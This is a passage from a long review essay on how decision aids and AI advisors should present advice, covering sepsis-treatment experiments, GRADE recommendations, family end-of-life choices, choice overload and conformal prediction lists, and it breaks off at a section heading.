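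A rule that recommends an action needs more evidence than one that only predicts risk. Even an accurate rule can fail to help patients because doctors ignore it or already know the risk, or because the recommended action is wrong for that level of risk. Reilly and Evans found that very few rules had gone through an impact analysis, a study of whether using the rule improves patients' care.

In 2002, Reilly and colleagues tested a rule in a Chicago emergency department that estimated the risk of serious complications in patients with suspected heart trouble and recommended how closely to monitor them. Among patients who turned out to have no complications, the share whom doctors sent to less intensive units rose from 21% to 36%. Patients who did have complications were no less likely to get close monitoring. The study compared these patients with earlier ones, so other changes at the hospital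 could have contributed to the results.

A broader comparison comes from Kawamoto and colleagues (2005), who reviewed 70 trials of decision-support systems. The systems significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of the trials. Four features independently predicted success:

- The system gave its advice automatically, as part of the clinician's normal work.
- It recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient.
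- The advice arrived at the time and place of the decision.
- A computer generated it.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. In the review's example, an assessment identifies a patient as depressed, while a recommendation would be to prescribe antidepressants.

This supports single recommendations, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The 70 trials covered different illnesses and tasks, and systems that recommended actions may have differed in other ways from systems that didn't. Automatic delivery, which saves busy doctors from having to look for the advice, was a much stronger predictor. *A national clinical decision support infrastructure* also emphasises automatic delivery, reporting that over 90% of such systems improved care in randomised trials.

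Most of these trials also measured what clinicians did, and fewer established that patients were better off. The distinction matters because, in Adam and colleagues' crisis-line experiment, naming an action made people follow a biased model as well as an unbiased one. Kawamoto and colleagues found that recommendations change behaviour, but whether the change is good depends on the recommendation.

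Research on feedback to clinicians about their past performance supports the same conclusion. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of computerized audit and feedback systems* found that the most important mechanism was support for concrete next steps. Clinicians who learned only that their results were below average had to work out for themselves what to change.

### Patients who don't fit the protocol

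The usual objection to protocols is that they lead doctors to treat unusual patients like typical ones. A doctor who sees that a patient differs from the textbook case should be able to depart from the standard treatment, but a protocol may discourage or delay this.

Morris argues in *Treatment algorithms and protocolized care* that a protocol which produces instructions from the patient's own data "is not rigid". Two patients with different oxygen levels, blood pressures and ventilator settings get different instructions. The protocol removes variation between doctors, so the same patient would get the same instruction from anyone on duty. A vague guideline leaves each doctor to fill the gaps, and much of the resulting variation reflects the doctor's habits more than the patient's needs.

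The reply is strong for differences the computer measures, but it does not cover those no one has entered. Henderson and colleagues' system could not decide whether a patient needed a drug to paralyse their muscles, because the doctors had never spelled out how they made that judgement. Staff also had to suspend the protocol during surgery, dialysis and transport, which its rules did not cover. The answer to the objection therefore includes the right to decline an instruction, because the protocol alone can handle only the situations its designers listed.

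A badly designed protocol can also make reasonable flexibility difficult. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* examined a protocol for waking intensive care patients and testing whether they could breathe without a ventilator. The hospital's record system encoded the protocol rigidly and in a way that didn't match how clinicians thought about the task. Even when they complied, they had to take extra steps to get credit in the system. Low recorded compliance in such a system could mean that staff rejected the advice, or only that they had trouble recording their work.

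In the intubation plan, the team makes most of its judgements about the individual patient before any emergency. Under the Difficult Airway Society's preparation chart (2025), they review the patient's history, examine the neck, consider intubating the patient awake, and check the equipment for all four plans. They can therefore choose a different plan for an unusual patient, but they do so before giving the anaesthetic.

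### When the right choice depends on the patient's values

Patients differ in how bad they consider different outcomes, and medical tests can't measure this. Suppose that a blood-thinning drug prevents 10 strokes a year for every 1,000 people who take it but causes 15 serious bleeds. The drug does more good than harm for someone who considers such a bleed half as bad as a stroke, but more harm than good for someone who considers them equally bad. It is worth taking only if the patient considers a bleed less than two-thirds as bad as a stroke.

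GRADE, a widely used system for writing medical guidelines, builds this into the wording of recommendations. A guideline panel considers the benefits and harms, how certain the evidence is, how much patients' values vary, and often the cost. It then makes one of two kinds of recommendation:

- **Strong:** The panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, or the reverse, for almost everyone. Nearly all well-informed patients would make the same choice, so clinicians can usually just follow it. Guidelines often write "we recommend".
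- **Conditional:** The panel favours one action, but the balance is close or uncertain, or patients' values differ enough that many would reasonably choose another. Clinicians should help each patient decide. Guidelines often write "we suggest".

The strength of a recommendation is separate from the certainty of the evidence. A panel can be confident that almost everyone would want a treatment even if it is unsure how large the benefit is. GRADE discourages strong recommendations based on weak evidence, except in life-threatening situations when the evidence suggests that a treatment may save lives. The strong recommendation for dispatchers to give compression-only CPR instructions, despite low-certainty evidence, is consistent with that exception.

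A conditional recommendation still names a preferred action, which can serve as the default if there is no time to talk. But an advisor that passes it on as a plain instruction leaves out the panel's most important message, that a sensible patient might refuse. The AI advisor in the blood-thinner example should ask how the patient feels about bleeding and stroke, then recommend the option that fits the answer. If the patient can't say, it should describe both outcomes and leave the choice open.

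### Do families want a recommendation?

Relatives often face the hardest of these choices. When a patient in intensive care is unconscious and unlikely to recover, the family may have to help decide whether to continue life support. They usually have hours or days to decide, so there is time to present the options. A recommendation could still ease the burden on the family, or it could put pressure on them.

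White and colleagues (2009) asked 169 people who were making decisions for critically ill patients to watch two videos of a doctor talking to a family. The videos were the same except that in one, the doctor recommended limiting life support. Fifty-six percent of viewers preferred the version with the recommendation, 42% preferred the version without it, and 2% found both equally acceptable. With a sample of this size, the true share who prefer a recommendation could plausibly be from 49% to 64%.

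A doctor who always gives a recommendation would therefore displease about four families in ten, and one who never does would displease more than half. Asking whether the family wants a recommendation takes a few seconds and avoids both errors. However, the viewers were judging a fictional case, and some might feel differently if a doctor recommended stopping treatment for their own relative.

Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The parents had generally made the decision in the United States, while the doctors generally had in France. The American parents expressed more guilt and more doubt about whether things could have gone differently. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined being the parents. Those who had to choose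 felt worse than those who learned that the doctors had made the same choice, mainly because they felt more responsible for the death.

Yet people in these studies were often reluctant to give up the choice, even though making it distressed them. Their distress is therefore a weak argument for taking the decision away. A recommendation can share the responsibility while leaving the family free to refuse. It should start from what the patient valued, as in: "You've told me that your father would not want to live without being able to recognise you. Because of that, I recommend that we stop the ventilator." The family, who know his wishes better than the doctor does, can then correct the doctor's account of them without having to judge the medical evidence.

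## Sepsis doctors given one treatment or several

Intensive care doctors often face choices that guidelines leave open, particularly when treating sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and the condition contributes to about one in five deaths worldwide. A patient's blood pressure may fall too low to supply the organs. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. But extra fluid can build up in the lungs, and some patients later need diuretics to remove it. Vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

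In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested whether doctors treating sepsis do better with one recommended treatment or several. The AI's advice was often poor for the patients in the experiment, so the results also show how well experts cope with a fallible advisor.

### How the model ranks treatments

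The model chooses from twelve treatments for the next four hours. Each combines a fluid option (diuretics, no fluid, up to a litre, or more than a litre) with a vasopressor option (none, one or several).

To rank the treatments, the model finds the 100 most similar patients in the records of a large US teaching hospital, based on their measurements, other illnesses and earlier treatment. It groups these patients by the treatment they received and calculates the share of each group that died in hospital. It recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

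Suppose 40 of the 100 similar patients received a little fluid and no vasopressor, and 8 of them died (20%). Another 10 received only diuretics, and 1 died (10%). If no other group did better, the model would recommend diuretics, although one more death among those 10 patients would have made the two rates equal. The doctors may also have given diuretics to patients who were already recovering. The model reduces this problem by matching patients on how sick they were, but it can't correct for anything missing from the records.

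Sivaraman and colleagues first checked the model against the records of 6,928 patients it had not trained on. Their method gives more weight to cases in which the doctor's treatment matched the model's recommendation. It adds 15 points for survival, subtracts 15 for death, and makes small adjustments for changes in organ function. Overall, the model's choices scored about 3 points higher than the original doctors'.

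This advantage disappeared in complex cases. The model scored about 3 points lower than the doctors for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, and 1.4 points lower when the plausible treatments were far apart on the grid. Neither gap with the doctors was statistically significant, but the drop relative to other patients was significant in both groups. Severe illness alone did not cause a similar drop. The model was weakest in the cases where a doctor might most want a second opinion.

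### The experiment

The researchers recruited critical care physicians across the United States in late 2025 and analysed 228 complete responses. Over three-quarters of the doctors rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. Each read four to six cases that were based on real patients and chosen for their complexity. One patient was an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure had fallen to 84/45. She was already breathing pure oxygen through a mask, and giving her fluid might have made her lungs worse.

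The experiment randomly assigned each doctor to one of three kinds of advice. Every doctor also judged one randomly chosen case without any advice.

| Advice | What the AI showed | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| Recommended Treatment | The treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death | 56.3% | 31.8% |
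| Options to Consider | Two or three treatments with low estimated risk | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | One to three treatments with the highest estimated risk | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Five experienced intensive care doctors, who did not see the AI's advice, had rated every possible treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A treatment counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient, and each case had between one and four optimal treatments. These five doctors disagreed enough about 28 of the 88 treatments to need a discussion, so "optimal" here means the best judgement of a few experts.

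Doctors could also choose two to four conditional treatments that were not on the model's grid, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and then starting a vasopressor if the patient did not respond. The AI had no way to recommend a sequence like this.

### What the results can support

Only one difference between the groups was statistically significant. Doctors who saw a single recommendation made optimal choices more often than those who saw Options to Avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002). They did not do significantly better than doctors who saw Options to Consider (p = 0.14) or no advice (p = 0.077). The researchers compared four groups with each other and corrected for the added chance of a false positive, so either of these two differences might have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

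The result also depends somewhat on the analysis. Sivaraman and colleagues had planned to compare the panel's full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the single recommendation did better than Options to Avoid, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). In a further analysis, they counted a treatment as good enough if it had the top rating for the case or at least 6 out of 7. After they adjusted for the quality of the advice, the single recommendation did significantly better than either kind of options or no advice. This was a secondary analysis, though, and the main one did not find the same advantage.

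Options to Avoid was also a weak comparison. It told doctors what not to do, whereas an option list gives them actions to take. Unaided doctors rarely chose the treatments it warned against, so the warnings usually had little to change. When the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of doctors choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 doctors said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid.

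Doctors made the optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions when given one recommendation and 47.9% when given several. If that gap is real, a single recommendation leads to one more optimal choice in about every 12 decisions. The quality of the advice cannot easily explain the gap, since following either format every time would have produced optimal choices in just over 31% of cases. The gap would have to come from what the doctors did with the advice. But the evidence for the gap is weak, and an earlier trial with primary care doctors found that several options could help.

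### How doctors improved on poor advice

The doctors did much better than the single recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this partly to "advice adaptation", in which a doctor follows part of a recommendation and changes the rest. To look for this, they checked whether doctors chose a treatment adjacent to the recommended one on the grid, meaning one that kept half of the advice and moved the other half by one step. If the AI recommended no fluid and no vasopressor, for example, giving no fluid and one vasopressor would count as adjacent.

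When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of doctors who saw it chose an adjacent treatment, compared with 25.5% of unaided doctors. When it was good, 21.3% chose an adjacent treatment, compared with 48.7% of unaided doctors. The increase for poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the effects of poor and good advice differed significantly.

Across all cases, 26.8% of doctors given a single recommendation chose the recommended treatment, compared with 8.0% of unaided doctors. The increase was not reliably smaller when the advice was poor, so the single recommendation caused some over-reliance. But it also reduced the share of doctors who chose neither the recommended treatment nor an adjacent one on the grid, from about 59% to 40%. When the advice was poor, those more distant treatments were much less likely to be optimal than the adjacent ones.

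A wrong recommendation can therefore help if it is close to the right answer and the person can adjust it. Adjusting it requires options in between, such as giving less fluid than the AI recommends or waiting an hour before starting a vasopressor. A pilot wrongly told to climb cannot correct the error by climbing more gently, and someone holding an adrenaline pen can only use it or not.

Doctors who saw Options to Consider chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, up from 15.6% without advice. When the list was poor, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. They also chose adjacent treatments less often than unaided doctors did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People may pick from a list instead of adjusting its options because it seems to cover the reasonable choices already.

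The evidence for adaptation has weaknesses. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it divides only six patients into those with good and poor advice. Doctors could also have reached adjacent treatments by compromising between their own plan and the AI's, without recognising that the AI was wrong. The compromise was often a good treatment in these cases, but it could have been worse if the advice had been further from the right answer.

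Interviews suggest that at least some doctors do more than pick a midpoint between their own view and the AI's. In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a different sepsis model. Seven ignored its advice, three either followed it completely or rejected it, and two always followed at least part of it. The other twelve "negotiated", choosing which parts to accept. One agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but turned the single recommendation into an ordered plan, wanting to start with fluids and add the drug only if there was no response within a couple of hours.

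Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, found similar reasoning among 25 doctors training in intensive care. These doctors used the same model as in the later experiment and worked on four of the same patients. One was surprised that the AI's figures favoured stopping both fluids and vasopressors, which led the doctor to realise that a sedative, rather than the infection, might be lowering the patient's blood pressure. The doctor still rejected the AI's plan, and decided to give some fluid and then stop treatment if the patient was improving.

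That doctor was using an interactive display that compared treatments, so doctors can also adapt when given several options. Just mentioning a treatment can affect whether doctors consider it. For a man with fluid building up in his body, 12 of 19 doctors whose AI advice mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of six who saw no AI advice. Nine of the 12 prescribed them.

### Does one recommendation leave more attention for the patient?

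Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation is quick to read, so doctors can spend more effort on the patient, while a list makes them work out why the AI favours several different treatments. Participants' comments partly support this. Of the seven doctors who wrote that the AI made them think harder about the case, five had seen the single recommendation. None of the eight who complained that the AI added to their burden had seen it. One doctor who saw Options to Consider found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

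After each case, doctors also reported how the AI had affected their thinking. Those given a single recommendation were more likely to say that it had given them an initial plan or made them question their own. They were also more likely to say that it had made them reassess the patient, the response closest to the proposed explanation, but this difference was not significant. Doctors did not rate the single recommendation as more usable than the other formats.

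The 2023 study gives the idea some indirect support. Clinicians found cases harder when the AI showed alternative treatments than when they had no AI, perhaps because the alternatives gave them more to consider. But the extra difficulty they felt could have come from useful thought or wasted effort.

Eye-tracking provides a more direct test. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward looked before and after they saw an AI's recommendation. Doctors glanced at the AI's screen about 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not look back more at the patient, the chart or the monitor. They may have reconsidered the patient from memory, since they had already finished their assessment. However, the study gives no sign that a surprising recommendation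 sends doctors back to the evidence.

The attention explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that one clear disagreement makes doctors defend or revise their own plan, while a list usually contains something they can accept without much thought. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving doctors a list that is as quick to read as a single recommendation.

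### Advice about doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which measured how much advice changes prescriptions. In it, 86 intensive care doctors set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the range of doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five patient measurements that contributed most to the recommendation.

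The AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with prescriptions made without advice. With an explanation, the shift was 85. Both shifts were significant, and the explanation added no detectable influence. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 millilitres an hour, which was not significant. Comparing the AI's recommendation with other doctors' doses is loosely like comparing a single recommendation with status information, but the two kinds of advice also differed in their source and in the doses they suggested.

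Doctors who said they found the explanations useful did not follow the AI's doses more closely. This is a reason for caution about the later experiment, which relied on doctors' own accounts of how each format had affected their thinking.

Nagendran and colleagues measured how much the AI influenced doctors' doses, not whether the new doses were better. The later experiment also assessed the quality of decisions. The single recommendation and Options to Consider both drew doctors towards the AI's choices, but only the single recommendation came with a noticeably higher share of optimal decisions.

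### Unsafe recommendations at the bedside

Researchers also used the simulated ward to test whether doctors can catch a dangerous recommendation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on all 38 doctors who took part. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

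The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and made a third of them unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. One was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are counted. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Stopping safe recommendations may have done patients little harm, because experts often disagree about the right dose and a doctor can reject one safe treatment in favour of another.

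The doctors in the simulation rejected bad advice more reliably than those in the 2026 experiment, who were drawn to poor recommendations about as much as to good ones. The errors in the simulation were extreme, while a poor recommendation in the 2026 experiment's written cases could be a plausible treatment that the panel rated below another. The doctors in the simulation had also committed to their own doses before seeing the AI's, so they had something to compare the advice with, like the people in the logic-puzzle experiments who had to answer first.

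But doctors can stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. After unsafe advice, they changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For scale, one patient in the later experiment was receiving 0.16. The unsafe doses were much further from what doctors would normally prescribe, so adapting even partly to them could mean a large and harmful change. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected some of these doses.

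Junior doctors asked for help in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. If asking for help counts as catching an unsafe recommendation, the two groups caught similar shares. But when the nurse, following a script, urged doctors to change their minds about an unsafe recommendation, two junior doctors who had planned to stop it let it go ahead.

### What happens with less time?

None of these experiments imposed a deadline on individual decisions. Doctors in the 2026 experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, and those in the 2023 prescribing experiment took about 80. In the simulation, doctors whose eye movements were recorded averaged 5.4 minutes per patient. In practice, doctors are interrupted and have other patients, but they can examine the person, try a small dose of fluid and see what happens. In a written case, they make only one decision, and nobody can see whether the patient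 recovers.

Taking a minute or two is reasonable when the decision covers the next four hours, but it would be far too long for a pilot responding to a collision alarm. Adapting advice also takes time, because the doctor has to understand the recommendation, find the part that doesn't fit the patient and work out a replacement. The pathologists relied more on their AI when they had only 10 seconds per image than when they had no countdown. If sepsis doctors under similar pressure simply accepted the single recommendation, they would make the optimal choice about 32% of the time in these cases, compared with 47% when they decided alone without a deadline. Their unaided decisions would probably get worse under pressure too, so the experiment doesn't show whether accepting the recommendation or deciding alone would be better for the patient.

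## Showing no option, one option or several

A person offered several options can choose none of them and carry on as before. An influential 1995 experiment suggested that doctors do this when a second good option makes the choice harder, but a much more recent trial found the opposite.

### Does a second option stop doctors from acting?

Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked family physicians about a patient with osteoarthritis who was due to be referred to a surgeon. Some doctors could also prescribe a particular drug, while others could choose between two. Collins (2025) reports in *More options, more action* that 72% of doctors prescribed a drug when they had one to consider, but only 53% did when they had two. Redelmeier and Shafir found similar effects among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery, and among legislators deciding about hospital closures.

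This is odd, because a doctor who would rather give the first drug than nothing has no reason to give nothing just because a second drug exists. Redelmeier and Shafir suggested that some doctors found it difficult to choose between the drugs and avoided the choice by sticking to the existing plan, a tendency called status-quo bias. If adding options strengthens this bias, designers of decision aids should keep their lists short.

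In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested this again with 402 American doctors. Each doctor judged two written cases, the first of which was an updated version of the osteoarthritis case. In the second, a patient with back pain asked for three more days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the doctor began the order, an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. The table shows how many doctors chose an alternative to the existing plan.

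| Case | One alternative | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis, 1995 | 72% | 53% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Osteoarthritis, 2024 | 57.5% | 67.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Back pain, 2024 | 30.5% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 55.2% |

Across both new cases, doctors chose an alternative in 62.1% of decisions when they saw two or more, and in 44.0% when they saw one. The adjusted odds were 1.90 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30). A third or fourth alternative made no detectable difference, although fewer than 70 doctors saw each of these longer lists.

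Several differences between the trials might explain the reversal. Altinger and colleagues specified the dose of each drug, told doctors to assume that all the options cost the same, and recruited from 46 states. They write that earlier studies sampled only academic physicians in a single state or province. They also cite a 2006 study that had already failed to reproduce the original result. In their own trial, 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41% of the others, and the main analysis did not adjust for this difference.

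Careless answers could explain part of the new result. A doctor who clicks at random picks an alternative half the time when offered one and two-thirds of the time when offered two, a rise of 17 percentage points. But the rise in the back pain case was 25 points. Random clicking would also have produced further rises with three and four alternatives, and there was no clear sign of these.

The extra drugs may have acted as a hint. Every alternative in the back pain case was an anti-inflammatory, so a doctor who saw three of them next to one opioid could guess that anti-inflammatories were preferred. Altinger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the menu grouped those treatments on one line and listed the milder ones separately. If the same thing happened here, the list worked much like a single recommendation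 to avoid the opioid, leaving doctors a minor choice between anti-inflammatories.

The choice was minor because the researchers had selected drugs with similar benefits and risks. The trial therefore measured whether doctors would leave the existing plan, not whether they could find the best of several unequal options. The doctors also had no deadline, and the researchers excluded 49 of the original 451 for answering too fast or failing attention checks. A short list may work well for moving an unhurried expert away from a bad habit when every item on it is acceptable. But the friend in the restaurant has a list on which one item could save a life and another would do little to save it.

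### When extra options hurt

"Choice overload" occurs when extra options make people less likely to choose, lead them to choose worse or leave them less satisfied. In 2010, Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. In a 2015 meta-analysis of what might explain such differences, Chernev and colleagues found that extra options did more harm when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, when people were unsure what they wanted, and when people were trying to decide with little effort.

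These conditions help explain the conflicting results. The doctors in the 2024 trial were comparing similar drugs they already knew, so a second one added little difficulty. The friend in the restaurant would have to compare very different actions that she knows little about. However, most research on choice overload concerns shopping and other everyday choices, so it is only indirect evidence about emergencies.

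### Seven seconds to save a drone

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested lists of different lengths under a time limit. Their 274 online participants watched ten videos of autonomous delivery drones. Towards the end of each video, the drone had a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds after a warning sound, six possible actions appeared, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one. Depending on their group, participants had one, two, four or all six actions available. The rest were greyed out because a simulated AI did not recommend them.

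People with one selectable action made more accurate and faster decisions than any other group. They also found the task less demanding than people with four or six actions did. Overall accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions, so most of the loss in accuracy and speed came from having any choice at all. By the ninth round, decisions took about 2.9 seconds with one action and about 3.5 seconds with more, based on the researchers' statistical model. In the first round, people with two actions were right only about half the time, roughly as often as if they had tossed a coin.

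But the single action was always right in the nine scored rounds, so anyone who clicked the only button in time saved the drone. No action worked in the tenth round, which the researchers didn't score. The experiment therefore shows how much speed and accuracy people lose when they have to choose for themselves instead of following a perfect advisor, but not what happens when the advisor is sometimes wrong.

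Suppose, as an invented example, that the advisor's first choice is right 70% of the time and its top two include the right action 90% of the time. If people pick the right action from such a pair 60% of the time when it is there, showing the pair saves 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% of drones, while showing the single action saves 70%. The pair is better only if people pick correctly more than about 78% of the time. For the single action to be better, the advisor must rank the two actions better than the person does, but it needn't be perfect.

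People shown a single action felt less autonomous than every other group. The gap grew during the experiment, reaching about 0.7 to 1 point on a seven-point scale by the fifth round. They also found the task less meaningful than people shown two or six actions did. Their motivation did not differ detectably, but Faas and colleagues point out that people used the system for only about ten minutes and that effects on motivation may take longer to appear.

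The experiment's restrictions may explain part of this loss in people's sense of control. A single recommendation normally leaves the person free to do something else, but these participants could only click the button or let the drone crash. On Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, that is closer to level 5, where the computer acts if the person approves, than to level 4. An advisor that recommends one action without blocking the others might reduce people's sense of control less.

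Among the groups with a choice, people who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions. Their sense of autonomy may have improved their decisions, or it may have come from doing well. Offering two actions seemed to protect people's sense of autonomy about as well as offering six. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that make little practical difference.

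These feelings matter more for some users than for others. A drone operator who spends years approving an AI's decisions might lose interest and stop paying attention, but a bystander following instructions in one emergency probably won't care whether the task felt meaningful. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tests a compromise for longer tasks, in which an AI narrows the actions available to people playing a wildfire-fighting game but lets them choose among those that remain.

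### Lists that grow with the model's uncertainty

A fixed-length list shows as many options in easy cases as in hard ones. Conformal prediction adjusts the length, so that a model gives one answer when its uncertainty is low and several when it is high. The designer sets how often the list should include the right answer, and the method calculates how long each list needs to be.

Suppose an advisor estimates whether someone's breathing trouble comes from anaphylaxis, an asthma attack or a panic attack. Its designers take nine past cases whose true cause is known and note the probability the advisor gave to that cause in each. From highest to lowest, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.

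The designers want the true cause to be on the list at least 80% of the time. If the next case is of the same kind as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being in the first eight. The eighth-highest probability is 0.30, so the advisor lists every cause it considers at least 30% likely. For a 90% guarantee, the designers use the ninth-highest probability, 0.10, as the threshold instead.

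| New case | Anaphylaxis | Asthma attack | Panic attack | List at 80% | List at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Anaphylaxis | Anaphylaxis, asthma |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Anaphylaxis, asthma | All three |

In general, with n past cases and a target error rate of α, the threshold is the probability at position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number. The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from how the model performed on real cases. But the guarantee holds only on average, so a model could list the right cause for nearly every adult and miss it for many children. The guarantee fails if new cases differ systematically from the old ones.

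### Do people choose better from these lists?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists with lists that always had three items. Each of the 450 online participants did one of three tasks: recognising objects photographed from odd angles, judging the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name referred to. Some participants had no help. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 items.

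People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three-item lists in all three tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three-item lists. When the researchers repeated this task with slightly longer conformal lists, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

The improvement was largest when the conformal list had only one item, so much of the benefit of a flexible list may come from the cases where it shrinks to a single answer. But the experiment had no group that always saw the model's top answer, so it can't show whether conformal lists work better than always showing that answer. On two of the tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people using the lists were. On the emotion task, the model alone scored 67.2%.

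Participants had no time limit for their answers, although those recognising objects saw each picture for only 0.22 seconds. Conformal lists made people clearly faster on the name task but not on the other two. Reading a list takes time, which can cancel out the time saved by having fewer answers to consider.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared showing no option, one option and several. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help, and the others saw the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal list. The top answers came with the model's confidence scores. Some images were ordinary photographs, and the researchers had degraded others with effects the model had not been calibrated for, such as heavy blur, frost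 or snow.

On ordinary images, people did no better with conformal lists than with the top answer or the top ten, and sometimes did worse. On spoiled images, the conformal lists helped more, especially when they were short. The 20 hardest spoiled images show why. The model's top answer was right for only one of them, but the conformal list contained the right label for 18. A single confident answer would nearly always have misled people on these images, and a list gave them a chance to choose correctly.

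That chance required a lot of reading. The lists averaged 30 labels for half of these 20 images and 91 for the other half. Participants took about 20 minutes for the whole set, or more than a minute per image, and those with the longer displays took slightly longer. Nobody could read 91 labels during a collision alarm, so when a list would be that long, an advisor in an emergency should say that it doesn't know the cause and recommend an action that is safe for most of the likely causes.

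### Should people be free to leave the list?

A list can also restrict people's choices, as in the drone experiment. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 online participants, who sorted distorted images into 16 categories such as dog, truck and clock. Participants had to pick an answer from the conformal list in the strict version, but could also choose "Other" and give a different answer in the lenient one.

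People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list. Those who could give other answers sometimes found the right one when the list lacked it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the list included the right one. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, while the model's top answer was right 84.8% of the time, so people's own ideas were usually a poor reason to override it.

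The accuracy of the strict version depends on two things:

accuracy = chance that the right answer is on the list × chance that the person picks it if it is there

A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were less likely to pick it from a longer list unless the image was easy. Always showing one item would give 84.8% accuracy in this experiment, because people would have to accept the model's top answer. A longer list that contained the right answer 95% of the time would do better only if people picked it more than about 89% of the time when it was there.

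The best length therefore depends on the people using the list, and designers have to find it by testing. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed up the testing by assuming that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also have found it on any shorter list that contained it. Designers can then use one response to infer how that person would have done with many other lists. In their data, this method found a good length with far fewer mistakes along the way than testing every length separately.

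The picture-labelling experiments had no reported time limit, and a wrongly labelled picture harms nobody. In an emergency, the strict version has a serious drawback, because if the right action is missing from the list, the person cannot take it even if they can see that every option is wrong. Doctors in the simulated intensive care ward stopped most of the unsafe recommendations they saw, and a strict system would have removed that protection. A strict system is easier to justify where people are known to override good advice more often than they correct bad advice, and where no available action is likely to be catastrophic.

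All three experiments asked people to name what they saw, not to decide what to do. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that research on these lists has focused more on whether they contain the right answer than on the consequences of the resulting decisions. In an emergency, an advisor that can't tell anaphylaxis from asthma has two causes on its list, but Resuscitation Council UK advises healthcare providers who are in doubt to take one action, which is to give adrenaline. An advisor should list several actions only if the possible causes call for different ones.

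### How people respond when the advisor is silent

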